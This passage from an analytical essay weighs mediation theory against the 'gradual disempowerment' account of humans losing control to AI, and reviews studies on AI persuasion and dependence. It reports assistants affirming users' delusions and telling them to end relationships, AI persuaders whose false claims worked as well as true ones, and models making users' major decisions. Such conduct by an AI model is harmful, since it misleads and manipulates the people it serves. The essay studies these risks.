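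But people in the contented country will use AI to help them think over the merits of AI administration. It would be hopeless to demand that they reflect without any aids, and Dorrestijn points out that people never have. The ancient Greeks and Romans who worked on their characters kept diaries, analysed their dreams, dieted and asked friends for advice. It is more reasonable to ask that people use more than one kind of help. If a woman discusses her AI companion only with that companion, she gets no independent view of it. She might talk to her brother, who never liked AI companions, or spend a month without hers. A mediation theorist can endorse this demand, because it requires people to compare different influences but not to escape all of them.

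Kanwal and Tran would extend AI designers' responsibilities to include how people form preferences. They propose to treat alignment as a problem of controlling how those preferences develop, and want that development to remain coherent, grounded in accurate information, protected from manipulation and open to people's reflective approval. These aims are sensible, but someone has to exercise that control. If a company or a ministry decides which changes in the public's values are acceptable, it gains a kind of power that no election has given it, so the proposal could easily worsen the problem it is meant to address.

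Even if everyone in the country reflected well, this standard would miss part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Sharma and colleagues say that a person can perceive accurately, judge authentically and act on her values even if the world doesn't conform to those values. So a citizen could be fully empowered in their sense and have no say in how her country is run. Sharma and colleagues recognise this and describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what they measure.

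The standard also commits Kulveit and colleagues to accepting a permanent loss of control if people choose it carefully. Suppose the citizens study the question for a year, hear every side and still hand over the administration to AI for good. By this standard, nothing has gone wrong. People do sometimes give up control after serious thought, as a monk does when he vows obedience. Unlike the monk, though, these citizens also bind their grandchildren, who may want something else.

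### Going by the power to change course

The last standard depends on what would happen if enough people stopped liking AI companions. We can apply it without deciding whether people should like them, but we need to know more about the contented country, so we will consider two versions of it.

In one version, parliament can replace the budget software and did so eight years ago after a scandal. A few districts still have human officials. Perhaps a tenth of the population doesn't use companions, and schools teach pupils how the benefit rules work and how to challenge a decision. In the other version, parliament has the same legal powers, but no civil servant has drafted a budget for twenty years, and every available system comes from the same two suppliers. People in both versions report the same contentment in surveys. By the standard of revision, only people in the second version have lost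 their influence.

This is the easiest of the four for a mediation theorist to accept, because the school's account of freedom already points towards it. Dorrestijn takes from Foucault the idea that people achieve freedom by actively coping with what influences them, not by being free from influence. Kiran and colleagues similarly describe freedom as developing "critical and productive relations to power". Both accounts need people who can push back against influence, but neither needs a human being who exists before technology.

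But they mostly push back on a small scale. Kiran and colleagues describe heart patients who were supposed to wear a mobile heart-rate device all day but didn't use it at work or on public transport, because its beeps would have revealed their condition to everyone. That is coping in Dorrestijn's sense, and it left the patients' insurers free to go on as before. Kiran and colleagues see this problem, noting that when an insurer pays for telecare but not for in-person appointments, some patients have no real way to opt out. A mediation theorist who adopted this standard would have to look beyond patients' room to improvise and ask whether, acting together, they could get the insurer to change its policy.

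Kiran and colleagues also observe that people who refuse a new technology have to keep the older one alive and defend the habits and norms that belonged to it. This observation matters more at this scale than at theirs. In the first version of the country, the tenth who live without companions do this for everyone else. Their neighbours can see what the alternative looks like and may one day want it, whereas a legal right to change course is worth much less to people who can't imagine an alternative.

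The main drawback for the disempowerment account is that measures of how much AI already does would show at most that there is a risk. What counts, as in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, is whether people could take control back. Testing whether people have lost influence requires finding out what would happen if they changed their minds, and in a contented country they seldom do. Parliament could test this by having officials run one district without the software for a month, much as a hospital tests its emergency generator.

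Why would the power to revise matter if nobody wants to use it? Kulveit and colleagues could say that it is valuable in itself, but then they would again be relying on a value that many cultures might not have shared. Mediation theory suggests a better reason, although its proponents haven't applied it to gradual disempowerment. If values change along with technology, the values that 90% of the country hold today are no more final than their grandparents' were. An arrangement that suits people perfectly now may not suit them once their values change, and without the power to revise it they would be stuck with it.

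This reason fails in one case. Suppose the system keeps adjusting people's wants so well that they never want anything it doesn't provide. They would never miss the power to revise, and their welfare might be excellent for as long as the system lasted. Kulveit and colleagues would call this a disaster. Mediation theorists could object that these people no longer take any active part in how technology shapes them. But both would be judging these people by a value they have lost, and such a judgment can be wrong, as a traditional villager's judgment of her granddaughter in the city sometimes is.

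## From single uses to economies and states

Nobody in the contented country decided that software should run it. A woman began talking to an AI companion after her divorce, a benefits office bought a program to clear its backlog, and a minister signed a budget that a model had drafted. A mediation theorist could describe each of these events in detail, but that wouldn't explain why thousands of people who never met made choices that pushed the country in the same direction. Kulveit and colleagues explain it largely by competition, which mediation theorists rarely discuss.

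### The complaint that mediation theory ignores power

The critics who accuse postphenomenology of a "political deficit" want different things from it. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* names Andrew Feenberg, David Kaplan, and Mithun Bantwal Rao and colleagues among them. Kaplan warns that the school risks being "naïve to power" if it leaves out political economy and history.

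Feenberg works in the tradition of the Marxist philosopher Herbert Marcuse. He argues that the people who control a technology's design build their own interests and assumptions into it, and that everyone else then sees the result as purely technical. One of his examples is the pavement. When engineers built pavements with high kerbs, a wheelchair user's inability to cross the road seemed like a private problem. Disabled people had to campaign for ramps before most others saw the kerb as a design decision. A philosopher who asked an ordinary pedestrian how the pavement shaped her experience would probably have learned nothing about this.

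*Is Critical Constructivism Critical Enough?* (2022) defends Feenberg's approach as an alternative to empirical work with an ethical focus. It also calls for an "agonistic" philosophy of technology, which would give conflict between groups a central place.

Bantwal Rao and colleagues draw on autonomist Marxism, whose adherents look for resistance more in production, where employers depend on workers, than in parliaments. This approach explains well how workers gained influence over factories, but Kulveit and colleagues predict that AI will end employers' dependence on workers. If that happens, a theory of resistance based on this dependence will be much less useful.

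Ritter (2024), in *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders*, complains that the school has become narrower than its founder intended. In 1990 Ihde outlined three research programmes: people's dealings with particular technologies, the meanings cultures give to technologies, and the overall shape of contemporary life. His successors have mostly pursued the first. Ritter attributes this to their wish to practise an "empirical philosophy" based on case studies of users.

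Such case studies can easily miss how a technology affects people who aren't using it. A woman who never flies still lives in a world where Australia is a day's flight away, and her son may move there. The method also gives researchers no rule for choosing which technology to study. They tend to pick recent ones, although the newest device isn't necessarily the one that changes life most. Ritter quotes another critic, Pieter Lemmens, who calls this tendency a "myopic fascination". Researchers who study chatbots because they are new could overlook a data centre's purchasing program, which consumers never see.

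Ritter also notices that no arrow in the school's usual diagrams runs from technology to the human. Wellner corrects this with reversed arrows, but her formulas still describe one "I" at a time.

Ritter proposes looking beyond particular devices, for instance from smartphones to digital technology in general, and asking how that technology changes the framework of people's experience. *Beyond the means?* (2025) likewise argues that Ihde and Verbeek undermined their own normative aims when they rejected Heidegger's account of the essence of modern technology. Heidegger thought modern technology makes everything appear as a stock of resources to use. This describes the furniture company's hiring software fairly well, since the software presents 4,000 people as a supply of scores.

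But neither remedy explains how single uses add up to an economy. Heidegger can help describe how the world appears to a manager who treats applicants as stock, but he doesn't explain why a manager who refuses to see them that way might lose her business to one who does. Feenberg comes closer because his account includes firms and their interests. He is mainly concerned with who controls a technology, though, and competition can force those people to act in ways they otherwise wouldn't.

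### How private uses become shared practice

Verbeek first answered Feenberg in "Resistance Is Futile" (2013), where he objected that thinking in terms of oppression and liberation revives the opposition model. He preferred Foucault's view that power also forms the people it acts on. Feenberg replied that he had meant a struggle between social groups with different interests in a technology, not between technology and society.

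This is a good reply, and it applies directly to AI. If shareholders gain from a hiring program and clerks lose their jobs to it, the two groups have opposed interests even if Verbeek is right that humans and technologies constitute each other. *Discovering Subjectivity in the Technosystem* (2020) suggests that the two approaches complement each other, since Verbeek explains what kinds of people technologies help form and Feenberg explains how technologies get their designs.

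Verbeek went further in "Politicizing Postphenomenology" (2020). As *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* describes it, a political postphenomenology traces how the feelings, bodily habits and moral attitudes people acquire through a technology become part of shared practices and public debate. It also connects mediation theory with the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought politics depends on people appearing before others who see and judge them.

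The chapter uses autobiographies written by language models to show how a private use can become public. A user asks ChatGPT to describe her and enjoys feeling recognised. Then something in the answer bothers her, perhaps because it is bland or wrong, and she corrects it. She then posts the description online, where others compare it with their own. In one Reddit thread, a user joked that ChatGPT's flattering portrait fitted "basically everyone on Reddit". Over time, users learn what to ask for and what to expect, companies retrain their models, and people's idea of a good self-description changes. Each user therefore always starts from standards that others have formed, and her own use helps to change them.

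This is a plausible account of how a norm spreads. The chapter's evidence comes mostly from blog posts, press articles and online discussions, so we can't tell from it how many people go through all these stages, or whether most simply accept the first answer. Changing a norm also doesn't by itself change an institution. The people in the Reddit thread changed each other's view of ChatGPT, but they had no say over its training or price.

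Users can sometimes influence a company by complaining together. When OpenAI withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. They succeeded partly because OpenAI wanted their subscriptions. To explain the reversal, we need to know how the company makes money as well as how much its customers had come to rely on the model.

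*The Activist Potential of Postmodern Phenomenology of Technology* argues that the school's ideas can be directly useful to political activists. Its author, Rosenberger, has written elsewhere about public benches with armrests that prevent homeless people from lying down. A bench is a small case, but the analysis leads directly to a city's policy, and campaigners can identify the council responsible.

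A market often has no equivalent of the council. Suppose students start using AI to write personal statements for university. Admissions officers get used to the polish, and an honest but clumsy statement begins to look careless. The chapter's four stages describe this change in standards well. But a student who dislikes the change will probably use AI anyway, because places are limited and the other applicants are using it. No one in particular has imposed this on her, so she has nobody to petition.

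### The complaint that nobody fights back

Feenberg and Kaplan think that mediation theorists neglect large structures. Jedlička's complaint about Kulveit and colleagues is that they neglect what people do inside such structures. In their scenario and in Kasirzadeh's, he finds only positive feedback, which strengthens a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. He finds no negative feedback, which counteracts a change, as when a thermostat switches off the heating.

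He describes several social mechanisms that could slow or redirect the spread of AI. One is how people interpret events. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its accounts were sound. Similarly, the political effect of redundancies may depend less on whether AI caused them than on whether the public thinks it did. A company that blames AI for redundancies caused by its own bad planning could set off a public campaign against AI.

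People may then organise. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", such as employees and suppliers who depend on the industry for their living, facing a movement of people who have lost work or autonomy. He points out that today's displaced workers are often highly skilled and may organise more effectively than workers could in earlier waves of automation.

Early decisions can also constrain later ones for a long time. Before the American Civil War, railways in the United States used more than twenty incompatible gauges. The Union's victory helped make one of them the standard, although the war was fought over other issues. Jedlička expects choices about how to train models and whether to release them openly to have similarly lasting effects. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, China and the European Union because their institutions differ, so he doubts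 that disempowerment would be uniform across the world.

Finally, he thinks close contact with AI could lead some people to grow attached to it and others to resist it. On attachment, he cites a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with touch-responsive robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for security while their mothers were away. Others would resist because people often try to recover a freedom they feel someone is taking away.

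Jedlička calls the most dramatic possibility a "social singularity", in which the expectation of extremely capable AI causes an upheaval before anyone has built it. The upheaval could then redirect or stop the development of such AI, so a forecast of disaster might prevent the disaster.

All of these mechanisms allow society to change AI. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who says that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička doesn't use the vocabulary of mediation theory, but in its terms he objects that the co-shaping in *Gradual Disempowerment* runs one way, with AI changing what workers, voters and audiences do while they do almost nothing that changes AI.

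Where this one-sidedness appears in the argument matters a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose almost all influence over the systems they live in. If they reach that conclusion by leaving out everything people might do to keep their influence, they have assumed what they set out to show.

### What Kulveit and colleagues could answer

Jedlička overstates his case, since Kulveit and colleagues describe negative feedback at some length. They say that ideologies tend to disappear if they ruin the communities that hold them, and that states eventually collapse if they fail to meet basic needs. They also describe cultural "antibodies", the wariness that societies slowly develop towards dangers such as spam and addictive social media. They argue that AI could weaken these checks, for example by producing new kinds of manipulation faster than people learn to recognise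 them. A critic can still fairly say that they underrate the checks.

Kulveit and colleagues also consider interpretation, though Jedlička claims they ignore it. The students who avoid radiology because they expect software to replace radiologists are acting on a belief about the future that helps make itself true, as in a bank run. Jedlička is right, though, that Kulveit and colleagues give far more space to beliefs that speed up replacement than to beliefs that might stop it. They hardly consider that the same students could join a union or elect a government that protects the profession.

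Gradual Disempowerment's most important reply is that resisters may lose, because it expects firms and governments that hold out against AI to give way eventually to those that don't. Suppose a union persuades one newspaper to keep its human translators. The union has succeeded, but only with one employer. If readers won't pay more for human translation, the newspaper may have to close, and the translators will lose their jobs anyway.

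Kulveit and colleagues can add that Jedlička's mechanisms depend on the systems that AI is changing. A strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers. People who interpret redundancies through news that AI selects and summarises may blame somebody else for them. Differences between countries last only as long as the slower countries can bear the disadvantage. Someone who resents AI can act on that resentment more easily if the people around her still deal with each other without it. Kulveit and colleagues expect avoiding AI to become harder as more of social life passes through it.

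Conflict can also speed up what the resisters want to stop. In Jedlička's own history of weapons, for example, the Second World War led to the Manhattan Project, whose success encouraged governments to spend far more on military science. A violent struggle over AI might similarly lead both sides to adopt more of it, especially for surveillance and weapons, so we can't simply count conflict as negative feedback. Jedlička seems to recognise this, since he says upheavals can strengthen the existing order if a government suppresses them.

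These replies are strongest late in the process, when employers and governments no longer need many people, so they don't show that resistance will fail. Early on, workers can still strike, voters can threaten a minister's career, and a boycott costs companies money. Jedlička's most useful contribution may be to direct attention to that earlier period, when a law or an organised profession could change what happens later.

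He is also more cautious than the charge of determinism suggests. He admits that past self-correction is no guarantee against machines smarter than us, and that history might follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts it. His paper widens the range of possible futures but doesn't say under what conditions each of his mechanisms would prevail. It therefore gives good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but little idea of how likely it is.

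### How people's choices can look like technology's own momentum

Technological determinism also has a weaker form, Jedlička explains. Its supporters accept that society influences technology but consider technical momentum the stronger force. Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) is the classic study of the idea that technology has escaped human control. Dotson (2015) credits Winner with the first analysis of what technological determinism implies for politics, and examines how citizens come to believe that a technology is unavoidable. That belief can be mistaken, and it benefits anyone who doesn't want their product put to a vote.

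Sometimes, though, people who say they had no choice are nearly right. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe reviewed sixty works from three leading journals on technology and society. He argues that scholars mostly use the term "technological determinism" to dismiss each other's claims, and that they should instead ask when technology does behave as if it had a direction of its own. He attributes this behavior to economic and military competition. People invent, buy and use every device, but groups whose technology makes them richer or stronger tend to survive and expand, while others shrink, fall under foreign rule or copy their rivals. Over a long period, this can make it look as though the technology was always going to develop that way.

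Bertram makes a similar argument in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, which concerns Marx's theory of history. He holds that societies compete economically and militarily, and that more advanced technology improves a society's chance of surviving. He is right to claim only a better chance, since less advanced societies sometimes win wars and advanced ones sometimes ruin themselves.

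An invented example shows how competition can change a country without changing anyone's mind. In a country with many private clinics, software decides which patients see a doctor in a tenth of the market. In the rest, nurses decide. No clinic ever alters its policy. But the software clinics have lower costs, open more branches, and therefore grow faster than the others. If $s_t$ is their share of patients after $t$ years and $g$ is their yearly growth advantage, then

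$$\frac{s_t}{1-s_t} = \frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\,(1+g)^t.$$

With $s_0 = 0.1$, the result depends heavily on $g$.

| Yearly growth advantage of software clinics | Years until they have half the patients | Years until they have nine tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 | 46 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 221 | 442 |
| None | Never | Never |

With an advantage of 10%, the share of these decisions made by software instead of nurses rises from one tenth to nine tenths in less than fifty years, even if no clinic owner switches from nurses to software. In reality, many owners would switch when they saw their rivals growing, so the change would come sooner.

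Roland is right that each owner is free to stay outside the door, but an owner who does may soon lose the clinic.

Dafoe also argues that determinist accounts and constructivist ones, which hold that social groups settle what a technology becomes, can both be right at different scales. A stubborn head nurse can decide whether her clinic keeps the software, but her influence largely disappears over fifty years and a whole country. This helps to explain why mediation theory and the disempowerment account can seem to contradict each other when they don't. Mediation theorists usually look at people like the nurse and find that they interpret, adapt and occasionally reject a technology, whereas Kulveit and colleagues look at the whole market and find pressure in one direction. The difference in scale also means that a mediation theorist can't infer from the nurse's freedom that the country is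 free to choose.

### When competition decides, and when people can

Competition produces this kind of drift only if the technology gives its users an advantage and competitors without it fall behind. AI often fails to save money when an organisation adopts it badly, and some organisations can fall behind without closing. A state hospital with guaranteed funding doesn't have to close because a private clinic is cheaper, although a government looking for savings may start to question the hospital's higher costs.

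Even when both conditions hold, competitors can escape the pressure if somebody sets rules for all of them. At the 2009 world swimming championships in Rome, swimmers broke 43 world records, many of them in new polyurethane suits. A swimmer who disliked the suits would probably have lost without one. No individual could end this pressure, but the sport's governing body did by banning the suits from January 2010. The ban worked because it covered every serious competitor and officials could see what swimmers were wearing.

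National governments can do something similar for firms. If a country requires a nurse to confirm every decision about who sees a doctor, the software clinics' advantage in the table falls towards zero. A tax that only halved the advantage would leave about twenty years before software clinics took half the market, which would help but not solve the problem. Enforcement would be harder than in swimming, because an inspector can't easily see whether the nurse is thinking or just clicking "confirm".

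Dafoe's argument applies most strongly to states, because no governing body has comparable power over them, but it applies more at some times than at others. Japan's Tokugawa rulers tightly restricted firearms for more than two centuries, while the country was largely at peace and had little contact with foreign powers. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese governments hurried to buy modern weapons. The earlier restrictions were real, but they lasted only while no stronger rival threatened the country.

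Jedlička could point out that blocs as large as the European Union can withstand slower adoption for a long time, and that foreign companies must accept their rules to sell there. This seriously limits competition in consumer products, but it is less reassuring about weapons or an industry that can move abroad.

Mediation theory can also explain how the growth advantage in the clinic example might change over time, which the competitive argument leaves out. Patients who dislike talking to a machine may avoid the software clinics, and if enough of them do, the advantage is negative and those clinics shrink. But investors might cover the losses for a few years, while patients get used to quick answers and begin to find nurses slow. The advantage then becomes positive, and competition spreads a preference that the technology helped to create. This links Verbeek's account of how people's standards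 change to Kulveit and colleagues' account of how one kind of firm displaces another, a connection none of them has made.

The process can also run in reverse. If a scandal convinces patients that the software neglects old people, they may return to clinics with nurses, and Jedlička's mechanism of interpretation then provides negative feedback. People have most control over the result when success depends on their own standards, as it does for a clinic that needs patients, and much less when it depends on something their standards can't alter. For example, an army that keeps human officers in charge because its citizens prefer it still has to fight an enemy whose software may decide faster.

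## What studies of AI use show so far

The clinics and the contented country are invented, but researchers now have a fair amount of data on real users and employers. Together, the two accounts make four claims that such data could support: AI shapes the people who use it, people hand decisions over to it, institutions come to need people less, and people lose the power to correct those institutions. Mediation theorists are mainly committed to the claim about shaping users. Kulveit and colleagues depend most on the claims about institutions, for which there is far less evidence.

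### What AI does to the people who use it

The clearest evidence that AI can change minds comes from experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the experiments on attitudes, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader that typically lasted about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

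The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further still.

AI seems to have won by writing far more than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When AI had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than those who had practised against it. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were misleading them.

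In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Talking to the same assistant every day may have a more lasting effect than a single conversation, but the experiments did not test this.

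These results strongly support the claim that AI can shape people. They also bear a little on whether institutions need people, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns could replace their professional persuaders with AI. This is relevant to Kulveit and colleagues' argument because a party that relies on thousands of volunteers to win votes can't stray too far from what they believe, and replacing them with software would remove that constraint.

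In these experiments, the researchers told the AI systems to persuade. Sharma and colleagues studied what happens without that instruction, using 1.5 million conversations between people and Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, so this is partly a company's study of its own product, though the findings are not flattering.

The researchers looked for situational disempowerment, in which a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions become distorted. Transcripts rarely show what a person's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such distortion. One Claude model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then graded the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential.

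About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In some of these, users suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and the assistant replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was even rarer. Moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

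A rate of one in 1,300 is low for any one user, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these severe cases daily. They also found signs of actual harm in 0.048% of conversations, where users appeared to have adopted a false belief and some had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. The true rate is probably higher, because users who never return to the conversation leave no record of what they did next.

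These figures are rough. The model's grades fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could still have graded moderate cases as severe or severe cases as moderate. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know whether this happened because assistants got worse, because people became more willing to confide in them, or because different people started leaving ratings.

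### Handing over decisions

The same conversations give some evidence that people let AI decide for them. Some users asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner, sent its answer word for word, and came back for the next message. A few regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most users had asked for a script or a verdict without Claude pushing them to, and few objected to what they got.

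Users' ratings suggest that they notice some of these problems better than others. People who regretted sending a message rated the conversation lower than average, while people who seemed to have adopted a false belief rated it higher than average, presumably because they thought they had learned something.

An AI assistant can make it easier or harder for people to hand over a decision. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how 25 language models respond when a user's agency, meaning her capacity to shape her future deliberately, is at stake. It gave each model 500 requests for each of six kinds of behaviour. One language model wrote the requests, and another scored each answer by deducting points from ten. These are the averages across all 25 models.

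| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Declining to become the user's romantic partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Encouraging learning | Helping a student reason without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
| Deferring important decisions | Leaving a major life choice to the user | 39.2% |
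| Correcting misinformation | Pointing out an error that the user hasn't asked about | 39.6% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Respecting an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, when it costs the user money | 42.1% |

When a user asked a model to make an important decision, the model typically expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% on deferring such decisions, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%. To check the model that marked the answers, 468 people rated 900 of them. The marking model agreed only moderately with their average rating, but individual raters agreed with the other raters even less.

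The benchmark shows only that many assistants would take over a decision if a user offered it. Its users were simulated, so it can't show how often real people hand over decisions or what happens to those who do. The newest models tested also date from mid-2025, and companies have since released several generations of successors.

Its most interesting result may be that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on maintaining social boundaries, but the company's later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. Companies can evidently build assistants that refuse to act as the user's boyfriend, which is encouraging for Verbeek's view that designers should improve technologies from within. But a later version may undo the improvement, and users have little say in whether it does.

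*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. From April to July 2025, the researchers studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, nearly all of whom used a chatbot every day. Most kept a video diary of their AI use and gave a two-hour interview at home or at work. In each city, the researchers also interviewed four participants together with a friend or relative, partly to check whether their accounts matched.

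Most participants thought AI had made them more capable, at particular tasks and in their lives generally. A woman in Singapore credited it with better emails, more respect from male colleagues and higher pay. A business owner in New York kept using her chatbot even after it promised her a presentation for investors and then, ten hours before the meeting, said it couldn't produce one. She felt that the help it had given her, including in leaving a religious cult, far outweighed this failure. People with unstable lives and little support tended to report the largest gains, while some confident people with settled lives reported none.

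Beacock and colleagues studied how people felt, and they admit that some of the gains may be illusory. Their sample was small, and they deliberately chose enthusiastic early users. Google, which sells a chatbot, funded the research and employs several of the researchers. Still, dismissing the gains would be a mistake, because some participants described concrete results. A mother who finally understands her son's autism diagnosis well enough to question his clinicians has probably gained something real.

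Their findings can also be reconciled with those of Sharma and colleagues. One of Beacock and colleagues' participants credited AI with helping her leave an unfaithful boyfriend. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations in which Claude called users' partners "toxic" and told the users to leave, and they treat these as potentially disempowering. The same breakup could therefore count as a gain in one study and a warning sign in the other. To tell which it was, we would need to know whether the boyfriend was unfaithful and whether she reached her own decision, and neither study could check this.

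The sense of power that participants got from using AI generally didn't extend to influence over the labour market, the government or AI itself. An actor in Berlin spoke of "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society. This shows that someone can feel more in control of her own life without feeling more in control of the institutions around her. It doesn't show that AI reduced anyone's political influence, since most people probably felt powerless over the labour market before they had chatbots.

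Some personal gains from AI may also disappear once everyone uses it. If better emails helped the woman in Singapore because her colleagues' emails were worse, her advantage will shrink when they start using AI too. Interviews with early users probably overstate such gains, because they are the people who have the advantage.

### Whether employers need fewer people

Employment data bear more directly on whether institutions need people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Its main sample follows the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American workers a month.

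The sample showed no widespread loss of jobs. Employment grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

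The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, and employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help them do tasks themselves. The researchers took this distinction from Anthropic's classification of what people ask Claude to do. The classification is useful evidence of how much work people hand over, but Anthropic is reporting on its own customers, and the data don't cover how people use other companies' models.

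Several economists doubt that AI caused the gap. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), David Deming of Harvard says the decline in junior hiring seems to have started about six months before ChatGPT, and he suspects remote work is the cause. According to the same article, the New York Fed found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research that offers a reason: remote work makes junior staff more expensive to train. Iscenko and Millet (2026) had already called the diagnosis flawed when an earlier version of the payroll study reported a 16% decline.

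The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* also reports that unemployment has risen among young people both with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. This is a good reason not to blame AI for all of the job market's weakness. A general slump is a poorer explanation of the gap between exposed and other occupations, because it should hurt young people in both.

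Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they control for remote work, and that it widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. But they also report that the gap shrinks when they control for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than their payroll data. They present their findings as early descriptive evidence and don't claim that they prove AI caused the gap. AI probably explains some of it, since remote work doesn't obviously account for the difference between jobs where AI does the task and jobs where it helps. Nobody has established how much of the gap AI explains.

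Even if AI caused the entire gap, this would be limited support for the claim that institutions need people less. Employers that hire fewer beginners still depend on their experienced staff, who could bring them to a halt. But a firm that trains few beginners now will have few experienced workers in fifteen years, and may then have to automate the experienced workers' jobs too, like the hospitals that run short of radiologists.

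### Why influence over users isn't loss of influence by users

None of these studies tests whether people are losing the power to correct institutions. The evidence on persuasion and dependence does not show that this loss has begun, because under both accounts AI would shape its users even if people kept their influence.

Evidence supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true. Let $D$ be the hypothesis that people are on course to lose their influence permanently, and $E$ some piece of evidence. By Bayes' theorem,

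$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(\neg D \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\neg D)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid \neg D)}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives $D$ a probability of 20%, or odds of one to four. She then reads that AI is more persuasive than champion debaters. If she thinks this result was 95% likely whether or not $D$ is true, the last fraction is one and her probability should stay at 20%. Now suppose she learns that governments no longer concede to strikes that would once have compelled them to. If that is 60% likely when $D$ is true and 15% likely when it is false, the fraction is four, the odds become even, and her probability should rise to 50%.

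The finding that AI affects people's beliefs slightly supports what Kulveit and colleagues say about culture, since finding no effect would have counted against it. The support is only slight because other media have changed beliefs without making people powerless. In the 1520s, for example, printed pamphlets were changing German readers' religion. Those readers did not lose their influence over their rulers as a result, and many rulers had to take the new opinions into account.

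Sharma and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment could occur "either with or without significant situational disempowerment". For example, a citizen can judge soundly and still have no say in how her country is run. Situational disempowerment may also occur alone, as when a nurse picks up a false belief from a chatbot but her hospital needs her as much as before.

Sharma and colleagues' findings suggest one way individual and societal disempowerment could be connected. Before people have to compete with fully autonomous AI, they will probably have to compete with other people who use AI assistants. Those who use assistants could outcompete people who work without AI by working faster or more cheaply, even if their work doesn't reflect their own values. Important work would then express human values less and less, even though people were still officially doing it. This mechanism is plausible,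 but testing it would require comparing what people produce with and without AI assistants, then tracking who wins business. Sharma and colleagues studied single conversations, which can't show either.

Beacock and colleagues' encouraging findings about users don't refute Kulveit and colleagues. People who feel more capable may still be losing influence as a group, much as the citizens of the invented country did while their incomes rose. The findings on delusions and persuasion don't confirm Kulveit and colleagues' claims either.

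### Measuring what people could withhold

A better test would measure implicit alignment itself, meaning how far institutions serve people because they need people's work. For a government, we would want to know how well it could manage if its citizens stopped cooperating. Let $R$ be its revenue, $W$ the part of that revenue that people could withhold by striking or refusing to pay, and $M$ the minimum it must spend to keep functioning. Its independence from its citizens is then

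$$I = \frac{R - W}{M}.$$

When $I$ is below one, the government can't do without them for long. In the invented country, $I$ rose from 0.8 to 2 and then to 5.7. The important change was the rise past one, which happened while wages still made up at least half of the average household's income.

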